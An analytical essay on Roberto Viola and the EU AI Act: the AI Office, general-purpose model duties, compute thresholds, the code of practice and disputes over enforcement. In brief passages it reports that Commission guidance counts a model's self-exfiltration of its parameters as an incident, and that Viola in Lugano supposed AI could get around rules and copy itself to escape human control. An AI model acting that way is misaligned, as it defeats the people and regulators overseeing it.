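# Roberto Viola on the EU AI Act, the AI Office and the rules for general-purpose AI

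## Viola's post and the rules the department enforces

Roberto Viola is the Director-General of the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT or DG Connect). The department drafted the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and houses the AI Office, which supervises the companies that make the largest AI models. Viola worked at the European Space Agency from 1985 to 1999, according to Techritory's *Roberto Viola*, a conference biography. He then joined the Italian media and telecoms regulator AGCOM as a director and was its Secretary-General from 2005 to 2012. He was deputy head of DG CNECT for three years before becoming Director-General in 2015. Techritory lists a doctorate in electronic engineering and an MBA, though one European Commission biography lists a "degree" rather than a "doctorate". Viola was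 still Director-General on 1 October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* quoted him on fibre networks.

A director-general is a civil servant who runs a department under a politically appointed commissioner. Directors-general control staff, priorities and the drafts their department sends upwards, but they cannot propose or pass laws. The commissioners propose laws collectively, and the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments pass them. Viola described this limit in a 2024 interview with Romane Armangau, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*, while a new Commission was forming. Asked about revising the EU's cybersecurity law, Viola said the department had finished its review and was waiting for the new Commission to judge what needed to change.

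The commissioner is now Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. She sets the political line and answers for it to the other institutions, for instance through the yearly progress report described in the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Lucilla Sioli, one level below Viola, directs the AI Office. She told the Washington think tank CSIS in *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025) that the office both carries out the AI Act and funds AI research and innovation. The office has no separate legal existence, because the Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats references to the "AI Office" as references to the Commission. A fine on a model developer is therefore a Commission decision. Viola's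 public statements show how the head of the responsible department reads the law, but they do not bind the Commission.

### The Act's four risk levels

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act is built on a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* sorts uses into four levels.

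- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses. An example is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score.
- **High risk.** Companies may sell these systems only after meeting strict requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs belongs here.
- **Limited risk.** A chatbot is the usual case. Its provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
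- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters fall here, and the Act adds no duties for them.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices. The newest ban covers "nudification" apps and other systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Sioli told CSIS in conversation that about 90 percent of the market is unregulated, but gave no calculation for that figure.

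### What makers of general-purpose models must do

The four levels work for a product with a known purpose but not for a large language model, which one customer may build into a spam filter and another into recruitment software. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

Deciding whether a model is general-purpose takes judgement, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet these criteria don't count, and some that don't meet them do. The guidelines are not binding, since only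 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based, but a company outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. A firm that adapts somebody else's model rarely becomes a provider. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the guidelines, it becomes one if the adaptation uses more than one third of the computing power that went into the original, and it then has to document only its own changes.

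Every provider has four duties under the current wording of Article 53, published on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. One is to keep technical documentation on the model, including its architecture, training and testing, and energy consumption. The company holds this documentation until the AI Office asks for it.

The model's provider must also give another set of documents, without being asked, to businesses that build on the model, because they need the information to comply with the law themselves. For example, a company that puts a language model into CV-sorting software is selling a high-risk system, and it cannot test that system properly without knowing what the model does badly.

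The remaining duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular must detect and respect opt-outs from data mining by authors and publishers. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it trained on, using the AI Office's template.

Providers of free and open-source models can skip both sets of documentation if they don't charge for access and they publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health or security.

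For models in that class Article 55 adds four heavier duties, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page:

1. The provider evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
2. It assesses and reduces systemic risks at the level of the whole Union, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
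3. It records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
4. It protects both the model and the physical infrastructure against attack.

The European Commission (2025) reads the reporting duty broadly. In its guidelines, it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. A provider would therefore have to report a breach whether a thief copied the model out of the company's systems or the model copied itself out.

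### The 10^25 threshold

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model there by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Capabilities are hard to establish before a model is finished, but a company knows roughly how much computing it is paying for. Under the Act, a model is therefore presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That threshold is a hundred times the rule of thumb for counting as a general-purpose model.

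For many large language models a provider can estimate the figure with one line of arithmetic, which the Commission gives in the annex to its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

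Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

The estimate for this model is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 percent in such estimates, but even a figure 30 percent lower, about 2.5 × 10^25, would be well above the threshold. To keep a model of this size below it, the company would have to stop training after about 4.2 trillion tokens.

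A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Using the Commission's values for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), training the model above would take about 84 days on 10,000 chips.

Providers must add to the total any later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. They don't count safety testing, failed experiments or the training of a "parent" model in distillation, the technique of teaching a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability and remain under 10^25. The Commission can use its power to designate models by decision in such cases.

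A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. It may argue at the same time that the model is less capable than meeting the threshold suggests. The duties still apply while the Commission considers this argument, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

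### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a phrase like "state of the art" gives engineers little guidance. The July 2025 code of practice turns the articles into forty concrete measures in three chapters. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and governments took part, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code.

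The Transparency chapter covers the documentation that providers owe to the authorities and to downstream businesses, and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy they must have. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes one of the Copyright chapter's specific commitments. Signatories undertake that their web crawlers, the programs that collect training text, will obey robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone on a website. Rights holders object that robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright and gives them too few options. Both chapters are open to every provider, but the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. It covers the evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security that Article 55 requires.

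Companies don't have to sign the code. A company that refuses, as Meta did in the dispute over the final text, has the same duties as those that sign and must prove in some other way that it meets them. The Commission suggests that such companies do a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the code, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Sioli compared the code to a checklist and told CSIS that the office would simply have more questions for a company that didn't use it.

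Supervision is more predictable for companies that sign the code, because the AI Office concentrates on whether they keep to it. The Commission may also treat the commitments a company has kept as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses these benefits for the chapters it leaves out. The Commission also promised to be patient until August 2026 with signatories that could not carry out every commitment immediately. It gave up little by promising this, because it had no power to fine any model provider before that date.

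Signing the code is not legal proof of compliance. Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume a company that follows them is obeying the law. The code is a stopgap until such standards exist. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has a seat, judged it adequate on 1 August 2025. The Commission could also give it general validity across the Union through an implementing act, a binding measure that member states' representatives can block.

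### Powers, fines and dates

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a provider to take corrective action, such as adding safeguards or recalling the model from the market. Businesses that build on a model may also lodge a reasoned complaint against its provider. The Commission has described its approach as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate", and it encourages companies to talk to the office informally while a model is in training.

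The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine as 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Act's highest fines are for banned practices and reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*.

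The duties and the powers to enforce them started on different dates. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* and the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT's *Application of the AI Act* give the original calendar as follows.

| Date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices; training staff to understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; EU and national supervisory bodies; penalties, apart from fines on model providers |
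| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed areas such as recruitment; transparency rules for chatbots; fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI inside regulated products; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For one year, the makers of new general-purpose models had binding duties, but no regulator could punish a breach. The Union has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas to 2 December 2027, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* records, but it did not change the start date of the general-purpose duties.

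## The case for risk-based rules, 2021 to mid-2024

Nine days after the Commission proposed the AI Act, two of the officials behind it defended it in the Italian online magazine Agenda Digitale: Viola and Lucilla Sioli, who then ran DG CNECT's directorate for artificial intelligence. In *European Commission: "Here lies the true strength of our AI Regulation"*, Sioli and Viola (2021) argued that the draft banned only applications "incompatible with a civil, democratic society". They said that beyond these bans, it regulated less than 10 percent of current applications, which had to meet just five requirements. They expected such rules to make people trust digital technology and therefore buy more of it, and to give start-ups that followed them an advantage over competitors abroad.

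### The bans and police facial recognition

The 2021 draft banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their weaknesses, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The facial recognition ban had exceptions for serious crimes. Sioli and Viola defended the exceptions, arguing that the conditions were very strict and that national parliaments could tighten them. Any system the police were allowed to use would also count as high-risk. Sioli and Viola called this a balance between people who wanted more AI for security and civil rights groups that wanted a complete ban. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) shows that the Commission had considered a complete ban and discarded it.

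The exceptions are inconsistent with the principle. If live facial recognition is incompatible with a democratic society, it is hard to see how a serious crime makes it compatible. The exceptions make more sense if the ban rests on proportionality, where the intrusion is too great for most purposes but acceptable for a few. The dispute is then about which crimes justify the intrusion and who authorises the search, and appealing to democracy doesn't settle either question.

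Sioli and Viola also rejected the complaint that the draft permitted mass surveillance, replying that many national constitutions and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already prohibited it. Eunews quotes Viola reassuring critics of facial recognition that the GDPR's rules were ironclad and that Europeans were "hyper-protected". The GDPR is a weak answer where the police are concerned, because it does not cover their work on criminal offences. A separate directive does, and it allows the police to process biometric data when this is strictly necessary and the law authorises it.

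The Commission discarded a ban on predictive policing in 2021, but lawmakers later added to the list of bans, and the final Act prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Viola defended this ban in Lugano on 18 December 2023, in a lecture to mark a prize from Fondazione Möbius, a Swiss foundation. The foundation's written summary, *Come regolamentare l’intelligenza artificiale (IA) a beneficio della società* (2023), gives the example of imprisoning someone for a crime they are only expected to commit. Viola called the ban a difficult choice but said that fundamental rights had to prevail.

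### Fitting AI into product law

Sioli and Viola thought readers had overlooked how the Act connects to existing product law, which the Commission had taken several months to work out. The Act extends CE marking to high-risk AI. A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, and it appears on goods from toys to pacemakers.

EU product laws come in two types. Under what the article calls the "old regime", which covers cars and aircraft, the law itself contains the detailed technical rules. Under the "new regime", which covers medical devices, the law sets essential principles and leaves the technical solutions to standards or the manufacturer. The Act treats the two types differently when AI is essential to a product's safety. Its requirements apply directly to a medical scanner's software, and the manufacturer deals with them in the same assessment as the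 rest of the device. They apply to a car's software only after the Commission has written them into the vehicle rules.

Only one article of the 2021 proposal, on reviewing the Act, applied to products covered by older sectoral laws, such as cars. This spared carmakers two sets of rules for one product, but it also meant that the Act's requirements would not apply to driving software, where a mistake can kill, until the EU amended the sectoral law for cars. The Commission expected no long delay, because it updates these laws regularly.

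The product-safety approach posed a different difficulty for companies that had never made a physical product. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) objected that it would be challenging for most companies, especially small software providers. Unlike a maker of medical scanners, a start-up that sells CV-sorting software probably has no staff who prepare products for assessment.

### Less than 10 percent, and five requirements

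The Commission estimated in its impact assessment that "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications would be high-risk, so the article's "less than 10%" leaves out the upper half of that range. The Commission made the estimate before lawmakers had decided which uses would count as high-risk, and justified it by saying that high-risk applications would be exceptional. It needed the number to calculate compliance costs. If every AI application in the EU had to comply, compliance would cost about 3 billion euros in 2025. Taking 5 to 15 percent of that gives 150 to 450 million euros, which the Commission widened to 100 to 500 million.

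Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, challenged the estimate a year later in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). He quoted the underlying research, which consultants had done for Viola's department and the European Commission had published as *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The consultants had assumed that high-risk systems made up 10 percent of AI investment, but wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the legal definition and on how companies reacted to the law. Voss countered that the sectors concerned made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. That figure is a poor substitute because it counts everything a hospital does, not only its high-risk AI.

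*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by the Munich organisation appliedAI, classified 106 uses of AI in companies under the drafts then being negotiated. It rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and left the other 40 percent undecided. The high-risk share of the sample was therefore between 18 and 58 percent. Even the low end is above the Commission's 15 percent, but the sample was not representative. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, the systems came mainly from industry and were skewed towards Germany and the EU. The study also predates a filter that lawmakers added to take some systems in the listed areas out of the high-risk class.

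A larger test, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, came out in 2026 and covers 628 German AI start-ups. Researchers used a language model to classify them and then checked the results by hand. Of the 559 they could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15 percent does not apply to German start-ups. That comparison is weak, because the Commission estimated a share of applications and the institute counted companies by their riskiest application. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 uses in total. If each of the 142 had only one high-risk use, the share of applications would be about 6 percent, which is within the Commission's range and below Viola's 10 percent, but it could be much higher if many of them had several.

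In the same data, another 26.3 percent of the start-ups had no high-risk use but did have transparency duties, so more than half of the companies had some duty under the Act. The statement that the Act regulates less than 10 percent of AI can therefore be right only if it refers to the high-risk rules alone, and nobody has shown that it is right even on that reading.

The five technical requirements concern data quality, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The Commission estimated that they would add 6,000 to 7,000 euros, or about 4 percent, to the cost of a system that takes 170,000 euros to develop. This estimate excludes the quality management system, a set of documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring that providers of high-risk AI must also have. The consultants' study, as quoted by the appliedAI Institute, estimated the first-year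 total for a company with 50 employees and one product at 216,000 to 319,000 euros.

Sioli and Viola also wrote that regulated applications would be subject to "a third party control", but this was wrong for most of them. Under the proposal, outside assessors would examine AI in certain products and remote biometric identification systems, and providers would check all other high-risk systems themselves.

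### Whether trust raises adoption

The economic case for the Act depends on rules increasing trust and trust increasing demand. The Commission's evidence in 2021 came from surveys. In one, about 56 percent of consumers in nine member states had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI. In another, 65 percent of European companies called a lack of trust among citizens an obstacle to adopting AI. A German survey of 500 companies found 87 percent in favour of risk-based regulation, but 54 percent of respondents also thought regulating AI inhibits innovation.

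These answers show that many people distrusted AI and that managers thought this mattered, but not that a law would change what anyone buys. Testing that would mean comparing the adoption of regulated and unregulated uses before and after the rules took effect, which nobody has been able to do because the high-risk rules were postponed. The spread of ChatGPT is some evidence against a strong effect, at least for consumer products, since Europeans took it up well before any of the Act's duties applied.

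The Commission was more cautious in its impact assessment than Sioli and Viola were in the magazine. It wrote that compliance costs make AI projects less attractive, that greater trust makes them more attractive, and that the overall effect would depend on the balance of the two. It also thought developers might move their investment to uses outside the Act. It expected public support to offset only part of the costs for small companies.

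Trust arguably matters more for small companies. A hospital may buy diagnostic software from Siemens because of its reputation, but a start-up without one could use a CE mark to earn the hospital's trust. The article also promised start-ups "sandboxes", in which they test products under a regulator's supervision. To support this idea, the Commission cited a study in which companies entering a financial sandbox raised on average 15 percent more capital over the next two years. The study is better evidence than an opinion survey, but it covers supervised testing in finance and is of little use for judging the effect of complying with the AI Act.

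The claim that the rules give European companies an advantage abroad has the least support. The Commission noted in its impact assessment that European companies would not have to meet the requirements in foreign markets, while foreign companies would have to meet them in Europe. Compliance therefore helps a European exporter only if foreign customers will pay for it or foreign governments adopt similar rules. Sioli and Viola counted on governments to do so, and mentioned Canada, New Zealand, Australia and an informal dialogue with the United States. In Lugano, Viola hoped that the Act would become a world standard, as the GDPR had. The appliedAI Institute found no difference in private funding between start-ups in different risk classes, so investors had not given high-risk companies less because of their future costs or more because of the prospect of a CE mark.

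### A law that would not easily become old

Sioli and Viola compared the Act to a slow-release medicine and wrote that it "would not easily become old". The law would contain general principles, technical standards would fill in the details over time, and lawmakers could change the list of high-risk uses. This approach can work when a new technique serves a known purpose. For example, software that sorts CVs is high-risk whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network.

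The risk-based approach did not work for a product without a fixed purpose. The Commission's proposal "made no mention of Generative AI", as Aspen Institute Italia notes, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states had begun to discuss such systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the position they agreed a week later left most of the detail to a later measure. Parliament went much further in June 2023. Its text would have required developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data and register their models. Developers of generative AI would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

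In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. France and Germany also had promising developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks, according to laRegione's *Intelligenza artificiale all’europea* (2023). The deal made the duties binding but applied the heavier ones only to the most capable models. A code of practice would set out the duties in detail.

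Nine days later, in Lugano, Viola sounded less sure that law could keep up. According to the foundation's summary, he said that predefined rules are difficult to set because machines seem, for the first time, able to surpass their creators. He listed the risks of invented answers, malware and instruction in making biological weapons. When an audience member asked whether AI would outrun the rules, Viola replied that it would certainly be able to get around them, and might even learn to copy itself and escape human control. He compared the problem to cybersecurity and trusted the community and a committee of experts to be vigilant and catch whatever happened. This defence relied on people noticing new dangers in time, rather than on well-chosen principles as in 2021.

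In January 2024 Viola gave a talk on regulating AI at the DLD conference in Munich (DLD, 2024) and published an article for Australian readers, *Building trust in artificial intelligence*. In the article, he advised Australia to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, since this keeps rules "future-proof" (Viola, 2024). France, Germany and Italy had used much the same argument two months earlier against binding rules for models. Yet Viola went on to defend those rules, arguing that other companies can build a model into products for many different tasks.

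That is a good reason to make developers document their models for the businesses that build on them. It does less to explain the heavier duties for the most capable models, which respond to what a model can do in anybody's hands and depend mainly on a compute threshold. Those duties regulate the technology itself. They may well be justified, but they have to keep pace with technical change, which Viola said rules on uses would not have to do. Lawmakers seem to have understood this. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, said in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe's security* that they had "intentionally left the possibility to amend the AI Act" in case systemic risk needed more clarity.

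Viola made the case in London on 30 April 2024, at an event for industry experts that the Aspen Institute UK's *The EU’s Approach to AI* (2024) describes as invitation-only. For the occasion, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published *The EU’s approach to artificial intelligence centres on excellence and trust*, which lists general-purpose AI as a "medium risk" application with transparency duties. This wording is not Viola's, and it differs from the January article, in which Viola told Australians that the most advanced models could pose systemic risks to society.

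## The AI Office and the dispute over general-purpose models, 2024 to 2025

The Commission set up the AI Office before lawmakers had adopted the AI Act, the law it was to enforce. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office inside DG CNECT and took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the Act did. Viola explained the placement that week at a DIGITALEUROPE conference in Brussels. According to Greenacre's *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules* (2024), he said the Commission had offered to house the office so that it could work with the teams enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DSA makes online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, and the DMA limits what the dominant ones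 can do to competitors. Viola said the enforcement teams had "plenty of experts in algorithms" and that the department also had a supercomputing branch.

The office was to have about 100 staff. It enforces the rules by evaluating models, investigating possible breaches and preparing the Commission's decisions. Under its founding decision, it must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the Union's competitiveness. Viola said this double mandate reflected the need "to always look at the two sides of the coin". The support includes "AI factories", which give developers access to EU supercomputers so that they can train large models. Viola said that start-ups were already using the machines and that large companies should join them.

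### One office with two jobs

The two jobs can conflict. If a European start-up trained a large model on an EU supercomputer with the office's support, and the model later turned out to be unsafe, the office would have to investigate a project it had helped to promote. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, questioned "bundling innovation, safety, and regulation" in one organisation when many of these aims conflict. They suggested that the office might have to concentrate on regulation if it couldn't recruit outside scientists, and that a new research institution, a "CERN for AI", could then take over the promotion.

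Viola's argument about shared experts is a good reason to keep the people who enforce digital laws together, but it does not answer this objection, because they could work together in an agency with no promotional role. A better defence of the double mandate would be that officials learn how developers train models by helping them do it, but in Greenacre's account, Viola did not go beyond the coin metaphor.

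Parliament's negotiators originally proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to *The case for an EU AI Agency* by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies. They got enforcement at EU level, but the office sits inside a Commission department.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared three ways to organise enforcement. The Commission could keep the work in a department, hand it to an agency at arm's length, or combine the two. They preferred the combination, but classed the AI Office as mainly part of a department. DG CNECT's yearly management plan governs the office, so the department steers its priorities and its share of the resources. Novelli and colleagues also thought companies might struggle to challenge a Commission decision if they could not see what the office had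 contributed to it. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no formal independence.

Political pressure from abroad is another argument for independence. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from a Brussels economics think tank, sets it out as a simple game. Call the EU's gain from enforcing its rules against an American company B, and its loss in a trade war D, where D is larger than B. If Washington does not retaliate, enforcement is worth B and the EU enforces. If Washington credibly commits to tariffs whenever the EU enforces, enforcement is worth B − D, which is less than zero, while doing nothing costs nothing. A Commission that has to think about trade therefore gives way. An agency responsible only for enforcement would ignore D, and threatening it would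 achieve little. (The EU would still pay D if Washington carried out the threat anyway.)

Bruegel nevertheless recommended an independent agency only for the DSA. It judged one unsuitable for the AI Act for now because it did not expect a separate agency to be both feasible and more effective. By March 2026, it had also found no evidence that the Commission had enforced any of the three laws wrongly, though the Commission could not yet fine model providers.

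### The empty posts

The AI Office had no head for its first months. Kroet (2024), in *Commission to look for head of AI Office*, reported for Euronews that the Commission would begin looking for one only when the Act had full approval. Two existing DG CNECT units did the work in the meantime. This was an odd reason to wait, since the Commission had founded the office early so that preparations could start before adoption.

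Three members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wanted an outsider to direct the AI Office. In a written question, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked for an international expert who could withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts", and for public hearings with the candidates. According to a photo caption in Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024), Viola refused to be drawn into the selection process.

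Viola said that job applications were flooding in and that the AI Office would grow to 150 people and be "quite an office", in remarks reported by Hersey (2024) in *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges*. He also warned that developers might become less willing to share their models with regulators for inspection. The office would depend on developers' cooperation until August 2026, when the Commission could first fine a company that refused.

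In June 2024 the Commission appointed Sioli, who already ran the department's AI directorate, to head the AI Office. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in DG CNECT, took over the regulatory unit. *EU AI Office* (2024), an analysis by the civil society group CAIDP Europe, called the new office a "slight adaptation" of the old directorate and complained of the secrecy around its creation. The posts of chief scientific adviser and head of the AI safety unit were still vacant, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Technical knowledge of advanced models mattered most in these two posts.

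Neither vacancy came up when Armangau interviewed Viola for Euronews in September 2024. Viola said that finding skilled people had looked like a challenge but that hundreds had applied, and joked that they wanted to work on the "right side of the force". Armangau also quotes him on strong interest from young professionals and on candidates from the private sector. The number of applicants is plausible, since *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (Kroet, 2024) reports that Sioli had put it at more than 500 in May.

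Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission still had no scientific adviser in May 2025, despite "dozens of applications". Petropoulos and Reddel pointed out that a suitable adviser could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company, and thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed such a person. Britain's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies within three months of its founding.

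Recruitment below that level was slow but went better. In December 2024, Voss (2024) counted about 85 staff in *Getting serious about AI rules*, only about 30 of them assigned to implementing the Act. He called for more than 200 to work on the rules alone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later put the total above 125. The safety unit had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute, so Viola's optimism was about right for specialists. It was wrong for their leaders, as the unit still had no head.

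### No more rules

"I don't think additional AI regulation is needed," Viola told Armangau in the same interview, though he qualified this with "for the time being". He said the AI Act was comprehensive and now had to be applied, together with the DSA, the DMA and the Data Act, which governs access to data. He saw Europe's weakness as industrial, saying that the "digital industrial revolution hasn't clicked yet" and that too few new companies were growing beyond the start-up phase. Member states' telecoms ministers had already asked for more implementation and less new legislation at a Council meeting in May that Viola attended, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 want a next legislative cycle with more implementation*.

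Viola also wanted the Union to agree with its partners on how to govern AI. The department had "strong working relationships" with several foreign AI safety institutes, particularly the American one, and wanted a coalition that also included Britain, Japan, Korea and Canada. This plan depended on a friendly government in Washington. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's AI rules at a summit in Paris and called for regulation that "fosters AI technology rather than strangles it". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Virkkunen was still seeking an international agreement on AI security, despite American resistance. The EU had also backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety.

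Viola made a much broader promise at another DIGITALEUROPE conference: "No new regulation coming from DG Connect in the next five years." The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the audience reacted with "surprised gasps and doubtful smiles". Its account is undated but links the remark to the Commission's 2025 work programme, which puts the conference in early 2025.

On 10 April 2025 Euronews' *Enforcing existing digital rules will help reduce strain on networks* described Viola's deputy, Renate Nikolay, as responsible for framing new telecoms rules. The Commission proposed these rules in 2026 as the Digital Networks Act. That year it also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is mainly about data centres and cloud services.

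Viola could reply that the first of these overhauls existing telecoms law and the second is meant to build capacity, so neither introduces prohibitions in a new area. But to a room full of lobbyists, "no new regulation" plainly means no new laws, and two within about a year do not fit that. Viola had no authority to make the promise in any case, because the commissioners decide what to propose. The narrower statement of 2024 has proved more accurate. The Union has since amended the AI Act through the AI omnibus, but the Commission has not proposed a second general law on how companies may develop and use AI.

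### Did the code weaken the law or exceed it?

Applying the existing rules to general-purpose models first required agreement on the code of practice, which was disputed even before drafting began. In July 2024 a group of MEPs wrote to demand that the AI Office involve civil society, academics and companies, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). The process that followed was open to more than a thousand participants, but Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups accused the office of giving American technology companies privileged access. Others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow.

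In March 2025 eight of the Act's negotiators complained to Virkkunen that the draft code made it voluntary for providers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, such as discrimination and election manipulation. They said they had never agreed to this and that a code could not rewrite the law. Seven were current or former MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament. The eighth was Carme Artigas, who had negotiated it for the Council.

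The disagreement comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as ...". That supports the negotiators, but the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A weak model can write discriminatory text as easily as a strong one, but only a strong one is likely to be much help in designing a biological weapon. On this reading, the drafters had grounds for treating the two risks differently.

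The negotiators answered that capabilities determine which models belong in the class, and that the provider of such a model must then assess every systemic risk it poses. They had the better argument for including risks to fundamental rights as a category, since the mention of those rights would be pointless if no such risk ever counted. It is less clear that every risk on their list must count.

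The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly addressed their concerns. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Benifei seems to have found this acceptable. He and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

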